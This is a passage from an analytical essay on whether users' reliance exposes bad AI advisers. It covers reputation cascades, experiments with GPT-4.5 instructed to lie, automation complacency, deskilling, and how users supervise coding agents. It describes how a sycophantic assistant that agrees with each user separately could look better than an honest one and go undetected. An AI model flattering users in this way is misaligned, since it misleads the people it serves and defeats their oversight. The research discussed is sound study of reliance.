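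The earlier results therefore apply in reverse. If an assistant's reputation starts at 55%, there is a 0.89 probability that users permanently accept it if it repeats the myth, and a 0.38 probability if it corrects the myth. Before a breakdown, each person's choice still reveals her private signal, as screening requires, but others mistake that signal for evidence about the assistant when it is evidence about what she believes.

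Pooling the signals makes this worse. When signals were informative, having the first fifteen people choose without seeing one another's choices was a good way to avoid a wrong cascade. When users judge advice by whether it agrees with them, the same approach would cut the correcting assistant's chance of permanent acceptance from 38% to about 6%, because a larger sample more accurately measures how many people believe the myth.

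A newspaper has to print the same story for all its readers, so its slant will annoy those who disagree, but a chatbot can agree with each user separately. If it always did so, every user would get a favourable signal about its quality, and it would look better than the most capable honest assistant. Two users could expose this by comparing its answers to the same question, but most people never see what an assistant has told somebody else.

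### Asking a second AI

A user who can't judge an answer may ask another AI system and see whether it agrees. If two assistants are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions, and the answer they agree on is right 94% of the time.

But assistants from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may repeat the same errors. Suppose that this leads both assistants to the same wrong answer on one question in ten, that their errors on the other questions are independent, and that each is still right 80% of the time overall. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is then 14%, compared with 6% if all their errors were independent.

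Asking more assistants doesn't solve this. If ten assistants with the same weakness all give the same answer, it is right only 73% of the time, which is worse than asking one. When each is likely to be right but they make mistakes independently, at least one of the ten usually gets the question wrong, whereas assistants that share an error all give the same wrong answer. Unanimity can therefore be a warning sign, at least when more assistants agree than anyone would expect to be right at once.

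Gentzkow and Shapiro found that competition between independently owned news outlets can reduce bias. Independent ownership may reduce bias less among AI assistants if their developers all train them on users' approval, since the assistants could all slant their answers towards the same user's views. If the shopkeeper pastes the first assistant's code into a second and asks it to confirm that the code is safe, her wording also invites the same agreement that made the first answer hard to judge.

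She would do better to ask for something she can check. If the second assistant describes a way to get into a test account without the password, she can try it herself. If it works, she knows the page is unsafe without having to trust either assistant. If the second assistant finds no way in, she learns much less, because both assistants may have missed the same flaw.

Disagreement between two assistants is useful even when a user can't tell which is right. On a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so she knows where a paid check would be worth most. She still doesn't know which assistant to stop using, and if she keeps the one that agrees with her, she is again judging advice by her own opinion.

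A human adviser may also change his advice if he expects his clients to ask an AI. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict what a client's AI assistant will say but doesn't know whether she will ask it. He wants her final estimate to be as close as possible to some target, which may be the truth. She averages the recommendations she receives with her own prior opinion, weighting each by how much she trusts it, and doesn't suspect him of adjusting his advice.

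Suppose that the true figure is 100, the client also expects 100, and the AI's figure will be 120. There is a 50% chance that the client asks the AI, and if she does, she gives all three opinions equal weight. By the paper's formula, the adviser should recommend 94. The client then ends up at 97 if she doesn't ask the AI and at 105 if she does. An honest adviser has given a wrong figure on purpose, and the client still doesn't reach 100 in either case.

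This also spoils the comparison as a test of the adviser. He and the AI now differ by 26 instead of 20, so the client sees more disagreement than there is. If she checks his figure later, she will find it wrong and may conclude he is less able than he is. If he knew she would never ask the AI, he could recommend 100. If he knew she always would, he would recommend 80, which would bring her estimate to 100 but leave him 40 away from the AI.

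Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 people, who made an initial forecast, saw advice and then gave a final forecast. When getting a personal AI's advice took an extra step, some participants didn't try and others tried but failed. In rounds with advice from two AI sources, participants gave some weight to each source but kept about a third on their own initial forecast.

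## Whether people stop following an AI adviser that is wrong

Reliance can expose a bad adviser only if people follow it less often than a good one. People do this in the models as long as screening works. Experiments can test whether they also do it with AI assistants, because the experimenter controls how often the assistant is right.

The most detailed test so far is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, in which Cameron Jones and colleagues ran four experiments with just over a thousand people. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before analysing any data. Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and said how sure they were. Most were puzzles about physics or probability. In one, a person in a canoe on a swimming pool moves a rock from the canoe into the water, and participants had to say whether the pool's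 level goes up or down. It goes down, but only 19% of students got this right in a trial run. Across all 30 questions, people did about as well as they would have by guessing at random.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Over the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers measured how often people gave in.

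### With and without the right answers

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, they switched to the adviser's answer 95% of the time if the adviser had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had been wrong in all four.

The adviser's record therefore mattered, but 61% is high for an adviser that has just made four mistakes in a row. In the queue of AI users, where a good assistant is right 90% of the time and a bad one 50%, four straight mistakes would cut an assistant's reputation from 95% to about 3%. The rate was high partly because the students had little faith in their own answers, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. But the students afterwards rated the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out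 of 7 for reliability, so many had followed advice from a source they considered unreliable.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who never saw the correct answers. They switched 90% of the time for the always-right adviser, 88% for the one that was right half the time, and 89% for the one that was always wrong.

With figures this high, a good record had almost no room to make a difference. The third experiment, with 420 students, addressed this by making it harder for the adviser to persuade people on the fifth question. Each participant got the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly assigned who would get feedback. With feedback, the always-right adviser talked 67% of people out of their correct answer and the always-wrong adviser 21%.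 Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

The difference between 38% and 48% in the two groups without feedback isn't good evidence that a bad record helps an adviser. The groups had only 97 people in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Going by the paper's statistics, if the always-wrong adviser's true rate is 48%, the always-right adviser's could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The experiment therefore rules out an advantage for the always-right adviser close to the 46 points seen with feedback, but a good record could still have a modest benefit.

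The participants behind the 67% figure had just learned that the adviser was right four times out of four and that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. They overrelied if judged by outcome, but their choice is hard to fault by Fok and Weld's standard, which judges the strategy.

For an onlooker, what matters is how far apart these rates are. Suppose a friend thinks the adviser is equally likely to have been always right or always wrong so far, and sees only whether the participant gives in during the fifth conversation. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that the adviser had been always right:

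| Fifth question | Feedback | Gave in to always-right adviser | Gave in to always-wrong adviser | Friend's estimate if participant gives in | Friend's estimate if participant refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% | 61% | 11% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% | 50% | 48% |
| Participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% | 76% | 29% |
| Participant sure and right | No | 38% | 48% | 44% | 54% |

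The friend learns a lot with feedback, especially from a refusal, but almost nothing without it, because the small shifts in the bottom row could be due to chance.

The students without feedback seem never to have formed a useful signal, or at least never acted on one, whereas users in the queue had useful private signals but set them aside. Having people choose without seeing one another's choices would therefore not help here, because their choices would contain no useful information to combine.

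### Clues that people noticed but did not use

The students without feedback resisted some of the AI's false advice. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, which covered questions they felt sure about, they sided with the AI in 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Something in the conversations helped them resist, but they didn't go on to treat the adviser as unreliable. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to blame the adviser for disagreeing.

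An adviser's accuracy affected people's opinion of it slightly more than it affected whether they followed it. In the second experiment, students followed the always-right and always-wrong advisers equally, but said the always-right one had made incorrect statements less often (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale).

The conversations did contain signs that the model was arguing for a false answer. In those cases it used less mathematics and more often began by sympathising with the other person's view. The best clue was that the model gave up its position in 8% of the conversations in which it argued for a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it argued for the truth. In these experiments, an adviser that backed down was almost certainly wrong. But GPT-5, which the researchers used in the fourth experiment, never backed down in 702 conversations. The clue is also weaker with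 a sycophantic assistant, which may back down when it is right.

The surer people were of their own answer beforehand, the more persuasive the truth was compared with a falsehood. The researchers combined conversations from all four experiments in which the truth of the AI's answer was unrelated to its record. The truth was about one percentage point more persuasive for people who were 50% sure of their answer, and about 17 points more persuasive for people who were 90% sure. Nearly all of this increase came from people who had been right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's chance of changing their minds fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who had been wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

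A shopkeeper who knows sales tax well has some protection against a false claim about a tax threshold, but probably very little against one about password security. Her confidence isn't a good guide to whether she is protected. In these experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to mislead about it, but those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly harder to mislead.

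### Why people had spotted bad human advisers

In earlier experiments on advice-taking, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people could sometimes detect bad advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues had expected the same with a bad AI, partly because of these findings.

Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to guess the year of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution, and then showed them an adviser's guess with a range around it. An adviser who guesses 1450 for the signing clearly doesn't know the date, and one who gives a range of nine centuries is acknowledging that he doesn't know. A guess of 1778 may also help the person remember something she can check it against.

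A person can learn much more about an adviser from a numerical answer than from a choice between two answers. Suppose her own guesses about dates are typically off by 30 years, a good adviser's by 10 and a bad adviser's by 100, with errors that follow a bell curve. If she starts out giving the adviser a 50% chance of being good, a guess within ten years of hers raises that to about 76%, and a guess a century from hers lowers it to about 3%. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence unless she knows the subject well, so she might need dozens of such questions to learn as much as she could from one guess a century from hers.

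In Pescetelli and Yeung's study, people learned to favour advisers who confidently agreed with them. Like the agreement heuristic, this works if the person is usually right. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed agreement as a clue. In the first four conversations, each student had answered two questions correctly and two incorrectly. An always-right adviser agreed with the two correct answers and disputed the other two, while an always-wrong adviser did the reverse. Both advisers agreed twice and disagreed twice, so students could not have told them apart by counting agreements.

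The researchers also suggest that an AI can explain away an implausible answer. That may be true, but it can't fully account for the result, because some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message giving the AI's answer, with no argument. Without feedback, they gave in to the always-right source 19% of the time and to the always-wrong one 16%, so they couldn't tell the two apart either. The two-option format and the balanced agreements probably matter at least as much as the AI's persuasiveness.

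This limits what the experiments show about ordinary users. People who are usually right about what they ask would have a clue that the adviser was wrong, which the students lacked. The design better represents people who consult an assistant about things they don't understand, which is a large part of what assistants are for.

Several other features could have made people easier to mislead than they are in daily life. The students earned nothing for correct answers and had only five short conversations in one sitting. The AI was instructed to lie, whereas most mistakes by real assistants are unintended. No popular assistant is wrong every time, so the adviser that was right half the time is the more realistic comparison. Without feedback, it influenced people as much as the others did. The experiment with older, paid participants gave everyone feedback, so the result without feedback, which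 matters most for screening, comes entirely from undergraduates at one American university.

### Human advisers and algorithm aversion

Ten years ago, many researchers worried that people were too quick to abandon algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) later found that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. If algorithm aversion still held for today's assistants, screening might be too harsh, with users dropping good assistants after one visible error.

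The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that people are now more likely to adopt an AI's answer than a human's from the first conversation. American adults recruited online discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and everybody saw the correct answers. Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In first conversations where the two sides disagreed, the figures were 83% for the AI and 50% for humans.

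The human advisers, however, were strangers, not experts, and the researchers had told them which side to argue. Their typical message was 56 characters long, while the AI's was 237. Even when defending a correct answer, the humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether people would prefer an AI to an accountant or a doctor.

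Mistakes reduced the AI's persuasiveness more than they reduced that of human advisers. An AI that was right half the time persuaded people in 74% of first conversations and 55% of final ones, while human advisers with the same accuracy went from 50% to 45%. This somewhat resembles algorithm aversion, but the AI started so far ahead that even after its mistakes it was about as persuasive as a human who had made none (51%).

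People in these experiments trusted the AI before they had evidence that it was reliable. When they disagreed with it, they followed its advice 83% of the time, and a perfect record raised this only to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening out such an assistant therefore depends almost entirely on users finding out that it was wrong, and users who get no feedback seldom learn of its mistakes.

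### Experts who stop listening to good advice

People can also follow an adviser less over time even though its advice stays just as good. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were equally good. People made a choice, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their choice. The AI recommended only good options, but participants never found out which options were good.

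One group received AI advice on every decision, while the other saw the message "No advice available" on two decisions in the middle of the series. The researchers chose those two decisions at random, though they had told participants that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people followed it.

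The effect of abstaining depended on how highly people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, 38% of recommendations succeeded if the AI had always given advice and 53% if it had sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, the figures were 73% and 68%. The researchers had predicted that abstaining would help more with self-rated experts, and the difference in its effect between the groups was statistically significant.

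They then looked at how the experts' behaviour changed, using only cases where the expert's first choice was poor and the AI could improve it. Experts who got advice every time accepted 56.7% of it early on and 41.4% later. For those whose AI sometimes abstained, acceptance went from 60.6% to 67.2%. These figures come from only 182 decisions. The final gap between the groups is fairly well supported, but the fall in the first group narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and the rise in the second could easily be chance.

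Wolczynski and colleagues attribute people's tiring of an adviser that is always right to the effort of comparing each recommendation with their own judgement. Experts who had received constant advice reported more mental effort (2.6 against 2.1 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that this effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of a 15-point difference, and people rated their effort only after making all their decisions.

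Another possible explanation is that the constant adviser annoyed people. On two of the middle decisions, it recommended the other good option to people who had already chosen a good one, so they had nothing to gain by switching. The researchers tested this explanation and found that experts who had met more disagreement were no less likely to take advice later. That is evidence against it, although the group was small.

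Whatever the reason for these refusals, an onlooker could easily misread them. In the simple queue, a person refuses because they have an unfavourable private signal about the assistant. Here the people most likely to refuse were those who rated their own skills highly, and this held whether or not their first choices were better. An onlooker who judged the AI by their 38% acceptance rate would underrate it, because it had never given bad advice.

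### When feedback leaves beliefs where they were

Feedback helps only if people change their minds in response. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each did 30 tasks, covering grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each task, people saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, and learned whether it was right, even if they had ignored it. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

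After 67% of the tasks, people stated exactly the same belief as before. On average, stated beliefs moved about half as far as Bayes' rule would require, but those that changed moved about 95% of the required amount on average. The low overall average therefore combines many reports that didn't change with a smaller number that changed about as much as they should. The 95% figure doesn't measure how well people learn, because it leaves out every time they didn't react.

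Some of the answers may be unchanged because people round them. Suppose a person thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds this view as firmly as if she had seen ten earlier results. By Bayes' rule, one more correct answer should raise her estimate to 73% and one mistake should lower it to 64%. If she rounds to the nearest ten, she will say 60% after the mistake but will still say 70% after the correct answer, even though her estimate has risen.

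Rounding probably doesn't explain everything, though. Some people never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy in all 30 tasks, even though the results they saw were just as surprising as those others saw. Their estimates were about 30 percentage points away from the AI's true accuracy at both the start and the end of a task series, while the others reduced their error from about 31 points to 21.

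A user's actions can reveal even less about her changing trust in an AI than a slider does. If she is right 70% of the time on her own, she can keep following the AI's advice while her estimate of its accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, and then may stop suddenly after one more mistake.

Biswas and colleagues found that people changed their stated belief after 30% of the tasks on which they had used the AI and 33% of those on which they hadn't. People apparently didn't learn more from a result when they had relied on the AI's answer themselves. But the reanalysis doesn't establish how much a change in belief affects what people do next, because it doesn't model the two together.

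### Changing the assistant when trust is too high or too low

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured that next step more directly. People solved 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant, saw the correct answer after each one, and then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Some were members of the public answering science questions, and others were doctors choosing a diagnosis based on a list of symptoms.

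Doctors' trust in the assistant after one problem predicted well how much they relied on it for the next. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. This partly supports screening, because people who lose trust in an assistant follow it less, but they do so even when it is right.

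The researchers then tried changing the assistant's behaviour to suit the user's level of trust. If trust was below 5, the assistant added an explanation supporting its answer. If trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. They also tested this with a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions:

- When trust was low, people rejected 44% of the model's correct answers, down from 65% without the explanations.
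- When trust was high, they accepted 42% of its wrong answers, down from 56%.
- Across both situations, the share of correct final decisions rose from 58% to 68%.

These figures cover only cases where the person and the model initially disagreed. Giving the same explanations all the time helped less, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions worse. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A message saying that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

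The groups were small, with 30 members of the public or 20 doctors in each, and everyone got immediate feedback, which most users of AI assistants don't get. The method also requires a measure of how much the user trusts the assistant. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, including how often the assistant had been right, but none of their estimates reliably identified the moments when trust was high or low, so users of a real assistant would probably have to report their trust themselves.

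Reliance may also fail to expose bad assistants because the intervention responds to how much people trust the assistant, whether or not it deserves that trust. In one version of the science task, the simulated assistant was right 64% of the time and people working alone were right 67% of the time, so users with low trust had reason to doubt it. The explanations still improved their decisions in that version, perhaps because they gave people something to examine. But if a developer responded to every loss of trust with a more persuasive explanation, users who doubted a bad assistant might keep following it, and their behavior would no longer show their doubts. Recording each user's trust before showing the explanation would at least preserve evidence of those doubts.

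## How checking and skill change over months of use

Experiments that last an hour can't show what happens after months of use. Over that time, a user's reliance on an assistant could gradually become a weaker test of its ability. She has less reason to check its answers if she keeps finding them correct, and she may lose the skill she needs to check them well if she hands over the work.

### When a check stops paying for itself

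Suppose the shopkeeper also has the assistant copy figures from suppliers' invoices into her accounts. She can check this work against the invoices. A check takes 2 minutes and, to keep things simple, catches every error. If she misses an error, she later spends 30 minutes working out why the accounts don't balance. Checking therefore saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 2 in 30, or about 6.7%.

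She doesn't know the error rate, so she has to estimate it. Statisticians often describe a belief about a rate with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which works as if the person had already seen *a* errors and *b* correct answers. The average of the belief is a ÷ (a + b), and each new result adds one to *a* or to *b*. If she starts at Beta(1, 9), she expects errors 10% of the time, so she checks. After *n* checks without an error, her estimate is:

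*1 ÷ (10 + n)*

After five clean checks, this is exactly one in fifteen and checking breaks even. After six, it is one in sixteen, and she stops.

With only six invoices, a bad assistant can get through by luck. The table shows how often this happens and what the errors then cost her.

| Assistant's error rate | Chance of six clean checks | Average cost per invoice without checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 0.6 minutes |
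| 5% | 74% | 1.5 minutes |
| 10% | 53% | 3 minutes |
| 20% | 26% | 6 minutes |

A check takes 2 minutes, so she is right to stop checking an assistant that is wrong 2% or 5% of the time. If she stops checking the assistant that is wrong 20% of the time, she spends an extra four minutes per invoice, or about 33 hours over 500 invoices.

If one of her first six checks finds an error, she keeps checking until she has 20 clean results in total, when her estimate of the error rate falls below 6.7%. An assistant that is wrong a fifth of the time would hardly ever produce that record. Overall, such an assistant has about a 28% chance of ending up unchecked, nearly all of it from cases where the first six checks find no errors.

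A friend who knows how the shopkeeper decides when to stop checking can learn from her decision. If the friend thinks the assistant's error rate is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, hearing that she stopped after six checks should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 77%. But hearing a year later that she still doesn't check adds nothing, because her only new evidence has come from errors that surfaced by themselves.

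A supplier might complain about an underpayment, for instance. Her reaction depends on how she counts the invoices she didn't check. Say she has processed fifty of these without hearing of a problem. If she leaves them out, her estimated error rate is still 1 in 16, and a single complaint raises it to 2 in 17, or 12%, so she starts checking again. If she counts all fifty as correct, her estimate has dropped to 1 in 66, and she would need four complaints to start checking again. The right count is somewhere in between, because silence is decent evidence where errors usually come to light, but almost none for a credence good.

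The shopkeeper in the example could avoid most of this by checking one invoice in ten at random, which takes an average of 12 seconds per invoice. With the assistant that errs 20% of the time, she would find an error after about 50 invoices, and that would usually lead her to check everything again. She doesn't do this because she considers only whether each check is worth the time it takes, and ignores what she could learn from it about the hundreds of invoices to come.

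Higher stakes would also keep her checking for longer. If a missed error lost her ten hours instead of half an hour, she would stop only after 291 checks without finding an error. But if a missed error mostly wastes somebody else's time, she has little reason to start checking. An employee who loses just 5 of the 30 minutes gains from checking only if the error rate is above 40%.

### Complacency in people who are supposed to be watching

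Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system too loosely because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), using a flight simulator in which an automated system sometimes failed to deal with engine faults. People caught more of these failures when the system's reliability kept changing than when it stayed constant. They became complacent when they also had to fly the plane and manage its fuel, but not when monitoring was their only job. This suggests that people directed their limited attention to where they thought they needed it.

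In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) tested whether better AI advice makes people try less hard. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each, gave some of them an AI system's recommendations, and randomly varied how good these were. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of these differences.

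The invoice example shows how a better adviser can lead to worse results. If the shopkeeper knows that her assistant errs 10% of the time, she checks everything and no errors remain. If it errs 5% of the time, she checks nothing and 5% of the entries are wrong. She still saves time, because the errors take up 1.5 minutes per invoice and checking would take 2. Putting in less effort can therefore make sense for the user, though an employer who wants good hires may disagree.

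The recruiters used an AI that predated today's chatbots, and each recruiter worked through a single batch of résumés. The experiment is good evidence that effort depends on the quality of advice, but it can't show how effort changes over months.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with help from a version of GPT-4 whose answers contained planted, plausible errors. A browser extension logged every click, scroll and keypress. People who let more of the errors into their final work often copied and pasted whole passages and skipped reading the task at the start. People who let in fewer errors tended to edit text after pasting it and to work more independently once they had verified an answer.

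Some participants hesitated over a false answer, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the answer. Counting follow-up questions would therefore overstate how much people check the chatbot's answers, especially if they consult no other source.

The study covered one time-limited session of about an hour and a half, and the link between habits and errors is a correlation. But researchers could use the same kind of log to follow people for months, without relying on their memory of how often they checked.

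### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Some of the best records of real use over months come from coding agents, which write and run code on a user's computer. Anthropic published data on how people supervise its agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings.

New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who have reached 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, with interruptions rising from about 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does before control returns to the user.

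Although the rise in automatic approval resembles the shopkeeper giving up on her checks, experienced users may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong instead of approving every step. They also interrupt more often, which wouldn't be expected if they had stopped paying attention.

However, part of the rise in interruptions could come from the switch to automatic approval. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but on automatic approval they can stop it only by interrupting, so they might interrupt more without being more attentive. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder plays down the increase, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase is only four turns in a hundred, though it nearly doubles the rate.

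Anthropic also suggests that some people may have turned off manual approval, which was the default at the time, simply because they preferred to work without it and had learned where the setting was. It is also unclear how much any individual changed. If people who had a bad experience with the agent gave up before their 750th session, those who remained would be unusually willing to let it run, even if nobody had changed their habits.

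Refusing permission prevents an action, while an interruption comes after the agent has started. If the agent is editing the wrong file, the user can interrupt and undo the edit, but if it has deleted the only copy of a database, an interruption may be too late. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the study, half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. Probably few people watch attentively for that long.

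Giving up manual approval loses little if people were already approving everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a later product announcement, reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit.

The 97% approval rate could come from either careful or careless review. Suppose that one action in a hundred is harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of actions, and someone who never read the requests would approve 100%. A careful user who also refused two harmless actions in every hundred would approve 97%, but so would a careless user who refused three at random. To tell these apart, Anthropic would need to measure the share of harmful actions that users refuse, for instance by planting requests that look harmful but do nothing.

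Auto mode, which lets the agent work longer without stopping for the user's approval, is now the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic claims that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it says the mode makes its models more practical for long tasks. If the claim is right, users lose little safety when they stop approving actions themselves. But they also stop refusing actions, and a careful user's refusals were evidence about the agent.

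### Losing the skill behind the check

So far, the shopkeeper's checks have caught every error. Suppose that after a year of leaving the accounts to the assistant, she catches only half of them. A check then saves her an average of 15 minutes per error instead of 30, so it is worth her time only when the error rate is above 13.3%. If she started with the same belief as before, that the error rate averages 10%, she would never check.

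Even if she still checked from habit, her results would be less informative. An assistant that errs 20% of the time would now have a 53% chance of passing six checks, up from 26% when she caught every error. Loss of skill and loss of effort could therefore reinforce each other, because a less skilled user has less reason to check, and checking less gives her less practice.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps, which doctors then used in some examinations but not others. It included only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

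Beforehand, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per thousand examinations (95% confidence interval about 16 to 105 fewer).

The study is observational, so the drop could have other causes. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres also became much busier, with colonoscopies rising from 795 to 1,382 (including those done with AI), and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. A comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without ever using AI would have helped separate these explanations.

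People who judge the news with a chatbot's help may lose skill in a similar way. Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and their images were genuine. Conner-Simons reports in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* that participants were 21% more accurate when a chatbot helped them. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without help was 15 percentage points lower than before the study.

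About a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at it. This matters because someone who doesn't notice that their checks have become less reliable will keep treating a check that finds no errors as good evidence.

The 15-point drop is also a before-and-after comparison. The study had only about 50 validated news items to draw on, so the later ones may have been harder, and participants may have tired of the task. The researchers classed a fifth of participants as "Dependency Developers", who moved gradually from judging for themselves to accepting what the chatbot said. That matches the proposed explanation but can't establish that dependence caused the drop.

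Randomised evidence comes from people who were learning a skill for the first time. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and those who had coded by hand averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

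The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). A programmer who never acquires that skill is less able to catch an assistant's mistakes later. Some members of the AI group still did well on the quiz, particularly those who asked the assistant to explain concepts or used it to understand code as well as write it. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

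The same caution applies to the news study's finding that some conversation styles were associated with better detection later, including a chatbot that asked guiding questions instead of giving the answer. These styles could also slow people down at the time, and a user who wants an immediate answer has little reason to choose one.

Shen and Tamkin's design supports a causal claim, but it covers a single session and a skill the participants never had. The colonoscopy study covers a skill people had built up over years, but its design leaves the cause uncertain. Researchers could test for lost skill directly by randomly assigning experienced doctors to several months with or without AI, then having all of them examine the same recordings unaided.

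### What people report about their own reliance

A survey that questioned more than 1,000 people in the United States six times over ten months found that they became less willing to hand tasks to AI and to disclose information to it, according to a summary from WRKdefined, a podcast network. Their willingness to delegate fell markedly for personal tasks but stayed fairly stable for professional writing. These results contrast with the evidence discussed so far, which might suggest that people rely more on AI the longer they use it.

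The summary describes this as calibration. The survey would support that only if it showed that people pulled back from the tasks AI does badly. They may instead have decided that they ought to write messages to friends themselves, however well an assistant could write them.

The decline may also partly reflect who kept answering. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) describes what appears to be the same survey, which had 1,007 respondents in the first wave and 514 in the last. Their average age rose from 38.7 to 40.4, about twice what ten months of ageing would add, so younger people seem to have dropped out faster. If enthusiastic users also dropped out faster, average willingness would have fallen even if nobody became less willing. Comparing each person's later answers with their earlier ones would avoid this problem.

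Records of actual conversations show a different trend. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 825,000 interactions donated by 300 users. Over time, these users asked ChatGPT a wider range of questions, including many more about health and mental health. They also disclosed personal data and treated ChatGPT as a companion more often.

The donors were heavy ChatGPT users willing to share their conversations with researchers, so they may not resemble the survey's respondents. A person may also become warier of AI in general and still use it for more things. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports both rising use and widespread opposition to letting AI make high-stakes decisions in the population as a whole. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which surveyed people in Switzerland before and after chatbots became popular,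 likewise found growing support for human control. Both studies measured opinions about who should make decisions such as medical diagnoses, not whether people check the answers they get.

In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 61.3% of programmers surveyed said their reliance had increased since they first adopted AI tools, and 14.5% said it had decreased. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found that heavier users of agents trusted them somewhat more, but were just as worried as lighter users about becoming too reliant on them. The finding compares heavier users with lighter ones, so greater trust may have led to more use as much as the reverse.

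*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time and found that the focus of their work shifted modestly towards verification. Engineers could still be checking each line less as they gain experience, because they may also have more code to check. If an assistant doubled the amount of code and engineers spent 20% more time reviewing it, they would spend 40% less time on each line.

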